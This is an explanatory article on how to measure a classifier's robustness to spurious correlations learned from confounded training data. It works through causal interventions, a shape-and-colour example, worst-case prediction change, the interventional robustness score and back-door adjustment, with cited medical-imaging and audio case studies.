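# How to measure a classifier's robustness to spurious correlations when its training data are confounded

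## What makes a correlation in training data spurious?

A correlation in training data is spurious if it links the correct label to an incidental property of the input and need not hold in other data. Most photographs of cows show grass, so a model can do well on them by relying on the grass, but it may then mistake a cow on sand for a camel. A model is robust to a spurious correlation to the extent that its output does not depend on the incidental property.

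A *classifier* is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$ (an image, a recording, a text) and returns a *label*, one of a fixed list of classes. Developers fit it to examples whose labels they already know. The ordinary way to do this is *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), which picks the function with the lowest average loss over the $n$ training examples:

$$\hat f = \underset{f}{\operatorname{argmin}}\; \frac{\ell(f(x_1), y_1) + \cdots + \ell(f(x_n), y_n)}{n}$$

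Here the loss $\ell$ is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The examples often come from several *environments*, which are data sources or conditions, each with its own joint distribution of inputs and labels. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) gives formal book reviews and informal tweets as two environments for one task. ERM pools the examples from all environments, so the classifier can learn any pattern that lowers the average loss on the pool.

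People who build a classifier usually want it to use only some of the properties that correlate with the label. A *core feature* is a property of the input that they intend the classifier to use to predict the label, such as a shadow on a lung. A *nuisance factor* is a property that should not affect the prediction, such as which hospital took the X-ray. A nuisance factor can correlate with the label in the data without a particular classifier using it, and robustness concerns whether the classifier does use it. *UNMASK* (2026), a paper on text classifiers, treats finding the correlated attributes in a dataset as a separate problem from finding which of them the trained model uses.

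### Causes, interventions and counterfactuals

Correlations do not show what would happen if someone changed the nuisance factor, so researchers use tools from causal inference. A *causal graph* has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effects. Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, describe a research centre that wants to detect a diagnosis from patients' written records, pooled from several hospitals. The diagnosis affects the text, and so does the hospital, through its house style and boilerplate. The condition is also more common at some hospitals than at others, so a classifier trained on the pooled records puts weight on formatting markers, and its accuracy drops at hospitals outside the training data.

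An *intervention*, written $do(Z = z)$, sets $Z$ to $z$ and cuts the arrows into $Z$. Variables downstream of $Z$ still respond to their causes as usual. A *counterfactual* describes what would have happened in one particular case. Here, $X(z)$ is the record this patient would have had, with the same diagnosis, if the hospital had been $z$. We observe only one version of each record, which is a large part of why robustness is hard to measure.

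Intervening on a word can show whether a review's sentiment depends on it, which correlation alone cannot. In a population of reviewers who like pizza, for example, both "pizza" and "amazing" correlate with positive reviews. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, points out that in the review "the pizza was amazing", replacing "pizza" with "movie" will usually leave the sentiment unchanged, while many replacements for "amazing" will reverse it.

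### Confounding and selection

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways a label can come to correlate with a nuisance factor, something that neither causes the label nor results from it. In *confounding*, the label and the nuisance factor have a common cause, the *confounder*. In *selection*, both influence whether an example gets into the dataset.

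Confounding is well documented in chest X-rays. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images carried a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the NIH. Most of the Mount Sinai images showed inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, and the labelling procedure there was also more liberal. A network trained to identify the source hospital from the image was right for more than 99.9% of the images from these two hospitals. The metal token that technicians place in the corner of the frame helped identify the hospital, but most regions of the image were enough on their own.

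The hospital influenced both the label and the look of the image. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. The AUC is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, and guessing gives 0.5. The pneumonia network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on the pooled test images but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH. This gap suggests that much of the pooled score came from telling the hospitals apart.

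To test this directly, Zech and colleagues drew training cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with the overall pneumonia rate fixed at 5%. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network scored 0.739 on pooled test images and 0.732 on images from a third hospital system. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the pooled score rose to 0.899 and the score on the third system's images fell to 0.641. Those images included only 39 pneumonia cases, so the 0.641 is a rough estimate, but the rise in the pooled score is hard to explain except by the confounding.

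Newer networks have the same problem. Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, trained classifiers on top of six pathology foundation models (large networks pre-trained on tissue images), using slides from two centres. They varied the association between class and centre from none to complete and always tested on slides with no such association. Accuracy fell as the association grew, across models and datasets, though two of the six models lost little accuracy on one breast cancer dataset.

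Selection is easier to overlook because the missing examples can't be inspected. Veitch and colleagues give an invented example. Suppose a training set includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and most romantic comedies reach that number but only excellent horror films do. Horror is then correlated with high ratings in the sample, even if horror films in general are no better than other films.

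The real case comes from the pandemic, when dozens of papers reported that a classifier could detect COVID-19 from the sound of a cough or a voice. Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2022), in *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, collected recordings from 67,842 people, 23,514 of them infected. Many came through the British government's testing service, where the vast majority took a test because they had reported symptoms. Infection and symptoms therefore both affected who enrolled. Under this kind of enrolment the correlation between having symptoms and having COVID-19 was 0.66, against 0.15 in a general population with 2% infected. (Some of that gap probably comes from prevalence alone, since a correlation coefficient shrinks when one of the outcomes is rare.)

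On a random split of these data, the best classifier reached an AUC of 0.846. The researchers then built a test set of 907 infected and 907 uninfected people, matched on age, gender, symptoms and recruitment channel, and the AUC dropped to 0.619. They suspect that unmeasured confounders account for some of the remaining performance. Selection explains only part of the correlation between coughs and infection, because COVID-19 does cause coughs. Enrolment inflated that real link, and it could also create links between infection and traits such as age that had little to do with it.

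A correlation can also arise more simply, when the label itself produces the nuisance factor. Grunenwald and colleagues simulate this case, alongside confounding and selection, by inserting into each text a word that usually matches the label. Although this correlation has a causal explanation, it may not hold when the classifier is applied to other data.

### A worked example: shape and colour

A small invented dataset makes the problem exact. Each image shows one object, and every variable has two values, 0 and 1. The images come from two collection sites, and the site $U$ is 0 or 1 equally often. The label $Y$ matches the site with probability 0.9. The colour $C$ also matches the site with probability 0.9, independently of whether the label does. The shape $S$ depends only on the label and agrees with it 75% of the time. The classifier gets the shape and the colour as input, but not the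 site. The causal graph is

$$C \leftarrow U \rightarrow Y \rightarrow S$$

The set-up is a simplified version of a real problem. Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, studied The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large archive of tumour slides from many hospitals. Slide colours differed by hospital, partly because hospitals stain tissue differently. Clinical features, such as the hormone receptor status of breast cancers, also differed by hospital.

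Colour and label agree with probability 0.82. This is the sum of the probability that both match the site, $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$, and the probability that neither does, $0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$. They agree when neither matches because there are only two possible values, so both must take the other one.

Both labels are equally common overall, so seeing colour 1 alone makes the odds of label 1 $0.82/0.18$, or about 4.56 to 1. Seeing shape 1 alone makes them $0.75/0.25$, or 3 to 1. Shape and colour are independent given the label, so the two odds multiply when the features agree, giving about 13.7 to 1, or a 93% chance that the label they both indicate is correct. When the features disagree, the odds divide, giving $4.56/3 \approx 1.52$ to 1 in favour of the label the colour indicates, or a probability of about 60%.

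So the most accurate classifier on these data always predicts the class that the colour indicates. Shape should affect its confidence but never the class it predicts. Given enough data and a flexible enough model, ERM produces these predictions. The alternative is a classifier that uses only shape, and the two compare as follows.

| Colour agrees with label | Shape agrees with label | Share of images | Colour-following classifier | Shape-only classifier |
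|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 61.5% | right | right |
| yes | no | 20.5% | right | wrong |
| no | yes | 13.5% | wrong | right |
| no | no | 4.5% | wrong | wrong |
| **Accuracy** | | | **82%** | **75%** |

Colour has no effect on the label, yet anyone choosing a classifier by its accuracy on held-out data from the same two sites would pick the one that follows colour. Among images with colour 1, 82% have label 1. If someone repainted every object to have colour 1, which is the intervention $do(C = 1)$, only 50% would have label 1, the same as before. Colour predicts the label only because it indicates the site, so within a single site it carries no information about the label.

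Colour's advantage over shape is also fairly small. If colour matched the site 81% of the time rather than 90%, it would agree with the label just under 75% of the time, and the best classifier would predict from shape instead.

Selection could have produced the same table. If colour and label were unrelated in a population, and a collector kept every image where they agreed but only about 22% of those where they disagreed, colour and label would again agree in 82% of the images kept. Shape would still agree with the label in 75%. Someone who had only the shapes, colours and labels could not tell which of the two processes had produced the table.

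In this example the classifier relies on colour because colour predicts better. Training dynamics can also matter. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a two-layer network trained by stochastic gradient descent. The core pattern is an exclusive-or, which no single input reveals, and the spurious one is a simple linear cue. During training, the spurious feature eventually suppresses the core one. The paper proves that this outcome is inevitable when the spurious correlation is as strong as it can be.

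### Why the data cannot settle what counts as a nuisance

In the example, colour was the nuisance factor by assumption. Eisenstein concludes that no meaningful definition of spuriousness is possible without knowledge of the domain, after examining a purely statistical rule that Gardner and colleagues proposed in 2021. Under that rule, every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious. In a toy grammar for restaurant reviews, "delicious" and "pizza" both correlate with positive sentiment, so the rule classifies both correlations as spurious, even though "delicious" expresses sentiment. The rule also misses real dependence. If reviewers negate their sentences exactly half the time, in good and bad reviews alike, "delicious" has no correlation with sentiment, yet changing the word still changes what the review means.

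A causal rule does better, but it is still not enough to decide which correlations are spurious. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of tides and moonlight. The phase of the moon affects both the height of the tide and the brightness of the night, but the tide does not affect the brightness. Statisticians would call the correlation spurious, but it is stable, and someone could reasonably use it to predict the tide.

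A correlation can also be spurious even when it has a causal explanation. Chest tubes treat a collapsed lung, so they often appear in X-rays of collapsed lungs, and Zech and colleagues warn that a classifier may learn to look for the tube. That correlation might hold in every hospital, but it is useless in an emergency department, where the patients who most need the diagnosis do not have a tube yet. Similarly, Coppock and colleagues did not want their cough classifier to rely on symptoms that people can notice for themselves, even ones that COVID-19 causes, because a questionnaire can detect those more easily.

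Few researchers use a causal definition. Bell and Wang surveyed 287 machine-learning papers on spurious correlations and found a causal definition in only 12 (4%). The most common objection to a correlation, made in 44% of the papers, was that it failed to generalise to new data. Another, made in 36%, was that it was irrelevant to the task. Users decide what a classifier is for, but once they have decided, whether a given correlation serves that purpose is a matter of fact. Bell and Wang therefore go a little too far in concluding that spuriousness is "in the eye of the beholder".

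Judging whether a correlation is spurious often requires knowledge from outside the dataset. *Robustness to Spurious Correlations via Human Annotations* (Srivastava, Hashimoto and Liang, 2020) gives the example of a model that predicts heart disease from obesity and is then used on patients who smoke, who tend to be thinner and sicker. If nobody recorded smoking, the data would not reveal the problem. The paper addresses this by asking crowdworkers what else might explain each training example.

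The shape-and-colour data also don't establish which feature is the nuisance, because no single training distribution can. If the classifier will only ever be used on images from these two sites, collected in the same way, ignoring colour lowers its accuracy by seven points with no benefit. The example therefore has to specify the intended use. We assume that the classifier is also meant for other sites, where colour may be related to the label differently or not at all. Under that assumption, colour is the nuisance factor and shape is the core feature.

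## How is the worst-case change in prediction defined?

One way to measure how much a classifier relies on colour is to repaint the object, leave its shape alone and see how far the output moves. Let $f(x)$ be the probability that the classifier gives to label 1, and let $x(z)$ be the counterfactual input, the same case with the nuisance factor set to $z$. The *worst-case prediction change* for an input $x$ is

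$$\Delta(x) = \max_{z,\,z'} \left| f(x(z)) - f(x(z')) \right|$$

where $z$ and $z'$ range over every value that the tester allows. The true label does not appear in the formula, so a classifier can have a change of zero and still be wrong about everything.

In the shape-and-colour example, colour has only two values, so each input allows one comparison. The colour-following classifier gives these probabilities:

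| Shape | Colour | Probability of label 1 | After changing the colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.932 | 0.397 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.397 | 0.932 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.603 | 0.068 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.068 | 0.603 |

Changing the colour changes the probability by 0.535 for either shape. This always moves the probability across 0.5, so the *flip rate*, the share of inputs whose predicted class changes, is 100%. The shape-only classifier gives 0.75 for shape 1 and 0.25 for shape 0 in either colour, so its worst-case change and flip rate are both zero.

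### The interventional robustness score

In *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms*, Suter, Miladinović and colleagues (2019) built a normalised score on the same idea. They designed it for learned representations, which are lists of numbers (*features*) that a neural network computes from an input for other models to use. In their example, a robot that grasps objects needs information about an object's shape and weight but not its colour, so the features it uses should not change when the colour does. A classifier is the case where the representation is a single number, the predicted probability.

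The score assumes that a set of factors generates each input and that no factor causes another, though the factors may share a confounder. In the robot's case, a 3D printer might produce certain shapes only in certain colours. The shape-and-colour images satisfy the assumption because repainting an object does not change its shape.

The calculation starts with the *post-interventional disagreement* (PIDA). For a shape $s$, a colour $c$ and a distance $d$ between outputs, it is

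$$\text{PIDA}(s, c) = d\Big(\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(S=s)],\;\; \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(S=s,\, C=c)]\Big)$$

In the left-hand average, the shape is set and the colour varies as it does in the whole population. In the right-hand average, the colour is set too. In the confounded data, 66% of the images with shape 1 also have colour 1, and the classifier's average output on images with shape 1 is 0.75. Setting the shape to 1 with $do$ removes this association, so the two colours are equally common and the average output is 0.664. Setting the colour to 1 as well raises the output to 0.932, and setting it to 0 lowers it to 0.397. The disagreement is 0.267 in both cases.

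Suter and colleagues then take the largest disagreement over all nuisance values (MPIDA) and average it over the core-feature values, weighted by how often each occurs (EMPIDA):

$$\text{EMPIDA} = \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\max_{c}\, \text{PIDA}(s, c)\Big]$$

In the example every combination gives the same number, so EMPIDA is also 0.267. Finally, they divide by the largest distance between any output and the overall average output, with no factor held fixed, and subtract the result from 1. The overall average is 0.5 and the most extreme output is 0.932, so the *interventional robustness score* (IRS) is

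$$\text{IRS} = 1 - \frac{0.267}{0.432} \approx 0.38$$

Suter and colleagues compare the score to the $R^2$ of a regression, with worst-case deviations in place of variance. The shape-only classifier scores 1. A classifier that used only colour would score 0, because changing the colour would move its output across its whole range. A classifier that outputs 0.5 for every image also ignores colour, but its score is 0/0 because its output never varies, so a tester has to decide separately how to treat it. Such a classifier is perfectly robust but useless, which is one reason to report accuracy as well. Suter and colleagues suggest choosing the best-performing set of features among those that reach a given robustness threshold.

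The 0.267 in the numerator is half of the 0.535 because IRS measures deviation from an average, not the change between two colours, and the two colours are equally common. If nine objects in ten had colour 1, independently of shape, the same classifier would still have a worst-case change of 0.535, but its IRS would be about 0.25. Two testers can therefore get different scores for the same classifier because their images contain different proportions of each colour. The pairwise change does not depend on these proportions, and it is easier to interpret. IRS is more useful for comparing features on different scales, which was its original purpose.

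### Probability, log-odds or decision

Suter and colleagues do not specify the distance $d$, and the choice matters a lot. A tester could compare probabilities, final decisions, or log-odds ($\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ for a probability $p$). The table gives the change and the IRS for the best classifier in the original example, where shape agrees with the label 75% of the time, and in a version where it agrees 95% of the time.

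| Output compared | Shape 75% reliable: change | IRS | Shape 95% reliable: change | IRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.535 | 0.38 | 0.182 | 0.81 |
| Log-odds | 3.03 | 0.42 | 3.03 | 0.66 |
| Decision at 0.5 | all flip | 0 | none flip | 1 |

The classifier gives colour the same weight in both versions, since changing the colour always multiplies the odds by about 20.8 and so moves the log-odds by 3.03. But when shape is more reliable, it outweighs colour, so no decision changes. The change in log-odds is therefore the more useful measure for checking whether training has removed the classifier's use of colour, though flips may matter more to someone who will act only on the final decision.

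Each measure has a weakness. Log-odds can exaggerate differences between predictions that are already confident. For example, a move from 0.98 to 0.999 is about as large in log-odds as one from 0.397 to 0.932. The flip rate depends on the decision threshold. If the original classifier predicted label 1 whenever the probability exceeded 0.35, repainting would flip the prediction only for images with shape 0, and the flip rate would fall from 100% to 50%.

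Even with a fixed threshold, "flip rate" can refer to different quantities. *Counterfactual Marginalisation* (Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues, 2026) compares the decision on the original image with the decision on a version whose nuisance value is drawn at random and can match the original. With two equally likely colours, half of the draws would leave the colour unchanged, so the colour-following classifier would have a flip rate of 50% under this definition, even though every actual change of colour flips its decision.

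The choice of distance may matter less for purposes other than measuring robustness. In *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) used three distances to compare methods for explaining a classifier. The distances treat the direction and size of an effect differently, but they gave largely similar results.

### Maximum, average or tail

Whether a tester takes the largest change or an average matters a great deal when a harmful value is rare, though it makes little difference with only two colours. Suppose shape fully determines the label, and a classifier predicts it perfectly for the 99% of objects in a common colour but gives the opposite answer, with full confidence, for the 1% in a rare one. Repainting an object from the common colour to the rare one reverses its prediction, so the worst-case change is 1. If the tester instead repaints that object in a colour drawn according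 to these frequencies, the average change is 0.01.

IRS can also fall below zero, as it does for this classifier, although Suter and colleagues describe 0 as no robustness. For either shape, the rare colour moves the output 0.99 away from that shape's average. If both shapes are equally common, no output is more than 0.5 away from the overall average, so the score is $1 - 0.99/0.5 = -0.98$.

Fawzi and Frossard (2016), in *Measuring the effect of nuisance variables on classifiers*, chose an average. They transform an image $x$ by a nuisance $\theta$, such as a rotation or an occlusion, and record the probability that the classifier gives to the true label $\ell(x)$. Their score is the mean over nuisances, drawn from a distribution that the tester chooses, and over images:

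$$\rho = \mathbb{E}_{x}\, \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[\, p(\ell(x) \mid T_\theta x)\, \big]$$

Here $T_\theta x$ is the transformed image. The classifier with the rare-colour fault would get 0.99.

Fawzi and Frossard's score also combines robustness with accuracy, because it measures confidence in the right answer rather than change in the prediction. If each object in the original example gets a random colour, the shape-only classifier scores 0.625, the colour-following one scores 0.582, and one that always outputs 0.5 scores 0.5. The first two scores are close because shape is a weak guide to the label, so neither classifier can be very confident in the right answer. On IRS, the shape-only classifier scores 1 and the colour-following one 0.38. A low average on Fawzi and Frossard's measure can therefore mean either that the nuisance disrupts the classifier or that the task is hard.

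Fawzi and Frossard found with their own method that a high average can hide failures. Their most robust network for recognising handwritten digits averaged 0.96 under mild geometric transformations. When they searched for the transformations it handled worst, they found fairly small ones that made it read a 2 as a 7, an 8 or a 3. Small black boxes placed on face images could also change the identity that a face-recognition network predicted, often when a box covered the nose.

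An average is easier to estimate, though. A bound proved by Fawzi and Frossard implies that about 740 random images are enough to estimate it to within 0.05 with 95% probability, however many dimensions the nuisance has. Random sampling gives no such guarantee for a maximum, because it can miss the nuisance value that changes the prediction most.

There are compromises between the two. Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, argue that training against the worst perturbation can be too conservative and reduce accuracy, so they propose robustness to most perturbations instead of all. A tester can also average over only the worst few per cent of interventions, as Ibrahim and colleagues do with the loss on medical images. For the rare-colour classifier, the average change over the worst 5% of draws is 0.2, because the harmful colour makes up a fifth of those draws.

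For spurious correlations, the maximum has one clear advantage. An average weights each nuisance value by its frequency, and frequencies are what tends to change between one place and another. A colour that 1% of objects have at the original sites could be the only colour at a new one. Ibrahim and colleagues let the tester take the weights from the test set, from a uniform distribution or from an outside population, which helps if the tester knows something about the new site. The maximum needs no weights, but it does need a list of the values to consider. (It is also a maximum over versions of one input, which differs from the worst error rate over a set of possible test distributions.)

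### The range of allowed values

Widening the range can only increase the worst-case change, so a figure reported without its range is hard to interpret. Averages also depend on the range. Fawzi and Frossard tested one small digit-recognition network under mild, medium and severe geometric transformations, and its robustness scores were 0.90, 0.76 and 0.30. Adding dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network, cut its error on ordinary test images from 1.26% to 0.88% but barely changed the robustness scores, which were then 0.90, 0.77 and 0.31.

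Testing only the two ends of a range can also miss an effect. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025) illustrates this with a drug whose benefit disappears at extremely high doses. A trial that compared no drug with an extreme dose might find no effect, even if a moderate dose worked well. Similarly, a classifier could respond strongly to medium brightness but give the same output for very dark and very bright images.

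The maximum should cover only values that could plausibly occur where people will use the classifier. If the range includes images too dark for anyone to make out the shape, the intervention has also destroyed the core feature, and a change in the prediction is no longer a fault. Some combinations of properties may be impossible. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, point out that a tester cannot change one property and leave the rest alone if the properties exclude each other.

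### Change for one input or on average

Goyal and colleagues measure the effect of a property, such as the presence of a car in a photograph, by the difference between two average outputs:

$$\text{CaCE} = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(C=1)] - \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(C=0)]$$

This *causal concept effect* keeps the sign of each change, so opposite changes can cancel out. For example, the effect is zero if half of the objects are large and half are small, and changing the colour from 0 to 1 raises a classifier's output from 0.1 to 0.9 on the large objects and lowers it from 0.9 to 0.1 on the small ones.

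| Objects | Output with colour 0 | Output with colour 1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.1 | 0.9 | +0.8 |
| Small | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.8 |
| **Average** | **0.5** | **0.5** | **0** |

Every prediction flips, but the causal concept effect is zero because the changes cancel out. Averaging the absolute changes instead gives 0.8. In general, the average absolute change is at least as large as the absolute difference between the average predictions, and the two are equal only when all the changes go in the same direction.

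IRS can miss the same fault, because it averages the outputs before it computes the distance. If the tester fixes the shape, changes the colour and lets the size vary, the changes in output for large and small objects cancel, and the classifier gets a perfect score of 1. If the tester also fixes the size, the score drops to 0. For robustness to a change of domain, Suter and colleagues hold every factor fixed except the domain itself. This prevents the problem for recorded factors, but changes that depend on an unrecorded property can still cancel.

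A zero effect is more convincing when the individual changes are also zero. Goyal and colleagues trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, using data in which 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. The causal concept effect of colour was zero, and the network made the same prediction for both colours of each bar, so the zero did not come from opposite changes cancelling out. TCAV, an older method based on correlation, gave colour the highest possible importance. The bar's orientation fully determined the label, unlike shape in the shape-and-colour example, so colour could not improve a classifier that had learned orientation.

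Abraham and colleagues define the effect for one case at a time. Their data include pairs of restaurant reviews that describe the same visit but differ in one respect, such as whether the food is good or bad. The individual effect is the difference between the classifier's outputs on the two texts. Averaging these differences estimates Goyal and colleagues' measure. Food quality is a legitimate reason to change a prediction about a review, but the calculation is the same for a nuisance factor.

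The change in prediction for an individual input is the better measure of robustness, because changes in opposite directions can cancel in an average, which doesn't help a patient whose diagnosis depends on the scanner. But measuring it requires both versions of the same input. A difference between averages can be measured from two separate groups of images, as long as the groups are comparable in everything except the nuisance factor.

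### Tests of the score on learned representations

Suter and colleagues tested IRS on dSprites, a standard set of artificial images of simple shapes that vary in five factors: shape, scale, orientation, and horizontal and vertical position. They trained five variants of the variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and reconstructs it from them. Each variant had ten features. For each feature, they identified the factor that it followed most robustly and treated the others as nuisances.

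They compared IRS with two older metrics of whether each feature captures just one factor. One uses each feature's importance for predicting each factor, and the other uses mutual information, a measure of statistical dependence. They also recorded informativeness, which is how well the features together predict the factors.

| Model | IRS | Feature importance | Mutual information | Informativeness |
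|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| DIP-VAE | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| FactorVAE | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Annealed β-VAE | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0.92 | 0.74 |

The model with the highest IRS, β-TCVAE, came last on feature importance and informativeness. Suter and colleagues attributed this partly to its small number of active features and partly to its designers not having counted shape as a factor when they tuned it. The plain VAE had the lowest IRS and tied for the highest informativeness. Five models are too few to establish a trade-off between IRS and informativeness, but they show that a representation with a high IRS may not have kept the information a user needs.

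The benefit of IRS is clearer in individual features. On average, one DIP-VAE feature varied almost linearly with the object's scale. It ranked in the top 18% of features by feature importance and the top 33% by mutual information, but in the bottom 4% by IRS. Moving or rotating the object could change the feature considerably even at a fixed scale. The older metrics measure one factor at a time, so they did not capture effects that were noisy or that built up across several factors.

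This experiment could not test whether IRS handles confounding, because dSprites contains every combination of the factors exactly once. Images with a given shape, for example, have the same mix of positions as images with any other shape. Conditioning on a factor therefore gives the same result as intervening on it, so the $do$ in the definition makes no difference.

*Measuring Disentanglement* (2020), a review of disentanglement metrics, also found problems with the score by testing it on representations whose quality was known in advance. IRS fell steadily as noise increased, as it should. But a perfect representation scored below 1, because the calculation sorts continuous factors into bins and the values within a bin still differ. A representation that stored each angle as a sine and a cosine, without mixing any factors, scored 0.8. The score also dropped when the calculation left out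 some factors that varied in the data, and it stayed high for some representations that did mix factors. Small differences in IRS between two models are therefore hard to interpret, especially if the testers used different bins.

Researchers still use the score for representations, as Ziogas, Al Shehhi and colleagues (2026) do for speech in *Variational decomposition autoencoding improves disentanglement of latent representations*. The most relevant later test is in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, where Almudévar and Ortega (2024) allowed the factors to depend on each other. They trained 36 encoders on each of three image datasets, including dSprites, and evaluated the encoders with one, two or three pairs of correlated factors, and in a confounded setting where one factor depended on all the others.

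Most of the existing metrics had a weak or negative rank correlation with IRS, even when the factors were independent. But Almudévar and Ortega also introduced a new metric, *minimality*, which is the share of the information in a feature that concerns its main factor. It correlated strongly with IRS on every dataset and at every level of dependence. This agreement between two very different calculations is some evidence that IRS measures something real, including when factors are correlated. However, Almudévar and Ortega used IRS as the standard for judging the other metrics, so they did not check it against a known answer. They also kept the encoders the same and varied only the dependence between factors in the evaluation, so their results do not show how IRS behaves for a model that learned a spurious correlation from confounded training data.

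## How can that change be estimated from confounded data?

A tester who cannot repaint objects will get the wrong answer by comparing the classifier's average output on images of each colour, because in confounded data the two groups also differ in shape. Shape 1 appears in 66% of the images with colour 1 but only 34% of those with colour 0.

| Classifier | Average output, colour 1 | Average output, colour 0 | Observed gap | Gap under intervention |
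|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour-following | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.64 | 0.535 |
| Shape-only | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0 |

At either colour, the colour-following classifier's output is 0.329 higher for shape 1 than for shape 0, and shape 1 is 32 percentage points more common among the images with colour 1 than among those with colour 0. Multiplying these differences shows that the classifier's gap is 0.105 too large. The shape-only classifier ignores colour, but its output differs by 0.5 between the shapes, so the same imbalance gives it a gap of 0.16. Confounding can also make a gap too small. If colour 1 appeared mostly with shape 0, in the same proportions, the colour-following classifier would have a gap of only 0.43.

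Goyal and colleagues describe the same problem in photographs. If cars and bicycles often appear together, a bicycle detector will tend to score photographs with cars more highly, even if editing out the cars would barely change its output. Statisticians call comparing photographs with and without cars *conditioning*, because it selects images that already have or lack a property. An intervention sets the property regardless of what else is in the image.

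### The adjustment formula

The observed average for a colour $c$ combines the average output for each shape with the share of each shape among images of that colour:

$$\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid C=c] = \sum_s \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid S=s, C=c]\; P(S=s \mid C=c)$$

Repainting every object changes only the shares. Colour does not affect shape, so after the repainting each shape is as common as it was in the whole population, $P(S=s)$. The average output for a given shape and colour stays the same, because an object looks the same whether it came in that colour or someone painted it. This gives the *adjustment formula*:

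$$\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(C=c)] = \sum_s \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid S=s, C=c]\; P(S=s)$$

We can estimate every term on the right-hand side from the confounded data. In the example, both shapes are equally common, so the colour-following classifier's average is $0.5 \times 0.932 + 0.5 \times 0.603 \approx 0.767$ for colour 1 and 0.233 for colour 0. The difference is 0.535, as it should be. The shape-only classifier averages 0.5 for both colours.

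The formula works because holding shape fixed blocks the only other route from colour to the output, $C \leftarrow U \rightarrow Y \rightarrow S$. A route that enters the nuisance factor through one of its causes is called a *back-door path*, which gives this method, back-door adjustment, its name. The tester doesn't need to know which site an image came from, or even that there were two sites.

Datasets record labels but rarely core features. Comparing colours within each label also gives 0.535 in the example, because the label lies on the same path. This comparison fails if the nuisance and the core feature are related within a label. For example, if one hospital's pneumonia patients are sicker than another's, comparing positive cases across the two hospitals mixes the effect of the hospital with the effect of severity.

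Adjustment gives only the average change among images with the same recorded factors, however much data there is. It cannot give $\Delta(x)$ for a single input, because no object appears in the dataset in both colours.

### An algorithm for the interventional robustness score

Suter and colleagues use the adjustment formula to estimate IRS. Their algorithm needs a set of images, the outputs for those images and a record of each image's factors. Suppose the example supplies 1,000 images in exact proportion: 330 for each of the two combinations in which shape and colour match, and 170 for each of the others. The algorithm then works as follows:

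1. Run the classifier on every image and count how often each combination of factors occurs.
2. Split the images by core feature, giving 500 images of each shape.
3. For each shape, estimate the average output under $do(S=s)$, using weights that undo the association between shape and colour.
4. Split each shape's images by colour and average the outputs in each cell. Find the distance between each cell's average and the average from step 3, and keep the largest.
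5. Average these largest distances over the shapes, weighted by how common each shape is.

The weight of image $i$ is

$$w_i = \frac{1}{N \cdot P(\text{fixed factors} \mid \text{other factors})}$$

where $N$ is the number of images and the probability is for image $i$'s own values. In step 3 the fixed factor is shape. An image with shape 1 gets a weight of $1/660$ if it has colour 1 and $1/340$ if it has colour 0. The 330 images with colour 1 then have a total weight of 0.5, as do the 170 with colour 0. The result is the same average of 0.664, and the same EMPIDA of 0.267, that the definition gave. If the dataset also recorded size, step 4 would need weights too, so that each cell had the same mix of sizes.

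The running time grows in proportion to the number of images, because each image belongs to one cell and a lookup table can find that cell immediately. The number of images needed is a bigger problem, since ten factors with five values each have nearly ten million combinations. Suter and colleagues report that the estimate usually works well when the core and nuisance groups contain one to three factors each. Continuous factors must be binned, and wider bins contain more images but make the score less sensitive.

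The estimate also depends on the causal assumption that the record includes every factor that affects the output and is related to the nuisance. If objects with colour 1 tend to be larger and nobody recorded size, the estimated effect of colour will include the effect of size. Goyal and colleagues doubt that anyone can meet this condition for natural images, because too many things vary along with any one property. Conditioning on the pixels does not help, because the property determines some of them.

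The score's assumption that no factor causes another also matters here. If a hospital's purchasing determines which scanner it uses, and the tester compares hospitals with the scanner held fixed, the comparison leaves out any effect the hospital has through its scanner.

### Rare and missing combinations

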